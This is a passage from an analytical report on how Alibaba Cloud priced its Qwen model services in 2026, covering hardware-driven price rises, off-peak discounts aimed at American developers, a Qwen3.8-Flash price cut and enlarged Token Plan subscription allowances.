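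Alibaba also expects AI to help it sell other cloud services. On the August call, Wu said that agents increase demand for ordinary processors, storage, databases and networking, and that Alibaba's open models bring more business to its cloud. A company that builds its product on Qwen3.5-Plus may well keep its data and software on Alibaba Cloud too. But Alibaba told investors in March that it expected model services themselves to become the cloud group's largest product by revenue, which would make it hard to sell them at a loss for long.

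### What Alibaba did with later prices

Hardware became more expensive in spring 2026, which tests how closely Alibaba ties its token prices to its costs. Alibaba Cloud's notice *Price adjustment for AI compute and storage services* announced higher prices from 18 April for AI computing and a related file storage service, citing rising demand and much higher procurement costs for core hardware. Caixin reported that prices rose by 5–34% for several computing products and by 30% for the storage service. Existing customers kept their old prices until they renewed.

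More increases followed. Caixin's *Business Brief (April 17)* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had issued three price-rise notices in four days, and that Tencent and Baidu had recently raised prices for their language models. Yet Alibaba left the Beijing price of Qwen3.5-Plus unchanged, and it had cut the model's prices outside China only weeks before.

This suggests Alibaba doesn't simply add a fixed margin to its hardware costs. It isn't strong evidence of a subsidy, because the margin may have been large enough to cover the increase. If the hourly rate for a B200 rose by 34% from $2.60, the serving cost at full use would rise from $0.058 to $0.077 per million tokens, still less than half the Beijing price. Better software was also raising throughput during the same months, which would lower the cost again.

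*Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June Alibaba offered international users of Qoder, its coding platform, 80% off Qwen3.7-Max and 60% off Qwen3.7-Plus between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Beijing time. Alibaba called this an "off-peak" discount and pointed out in a post on X that these hours cover most of the working day in the Americas.

Spare capacity and competition could both explain the discount. Computing can be scarce during the Chinese working day and plentiful at night, so serving night-time customers may cost Alibaba little. But if Alibaba had only wanted to fill idle servers, it could have advertised mainly to customers at home. It offered the discount there only on a related tool, Qoderwork, and aimed its announcement at American developers, whose business it competes for with companies such as Anthropic. The Beijing list price is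 equally low at noon, which neither motive explains.

In August, when computing was still scarce, Alibaba Cloud cut the regular price of Qwen3.8-Flash from 1 yuan to 0.8 yuan for input and from 3 yuan to 2.7 yuan for output, according to its notice, reproduced in 第一财经's *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026). The new input price is the same as Qwen3.5-Plus's lowest input price, and the new output price is 44% below Qwen3.5-Plus's lowest output price.

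That same month, Xu had told investors that Alibaba had strong pricing power because supply was tight. That claim is compatible with the price cut if Alibaba can charge more for its best models while competing on price with its cheaper ones. Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Plus fit this pattern, with higher list prices for short requests. A cheaper model may also cost less to run, and the notice gives no reason for the cut.

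Alibaba made its Token Plan subscriptions more generous from 9 November. The plan gives individual customers a monthly allowance of credits to spend on various models and tools. 凤凰网's *阿里云Token Plan额度上调超70%* (2026) describes the changes.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Monthly credits | Reduction in cost per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 39 yuan | 11,500 to 20,000 | 42.5% |
| Essential | 79 yuan | 25,500 to 45,000 | 43.3% |
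| Standard | 139 yuan | 45,000 to 80,000 | 43.8% |
| Pro | 499 to 312 yuan | 180,000 to 200,000 | 43.7% |

Alibaba gave the larger allowances to existing subscribers too, so it wasn't just a promotion to attract new ones. The cost to Alibaba is probably lower than the table's figures, because many subscribers left credits unused before and will hardly use more now. The exception is Pro, where Alibaba gives up 187 yuan a month per subscriber, however little they use the service.
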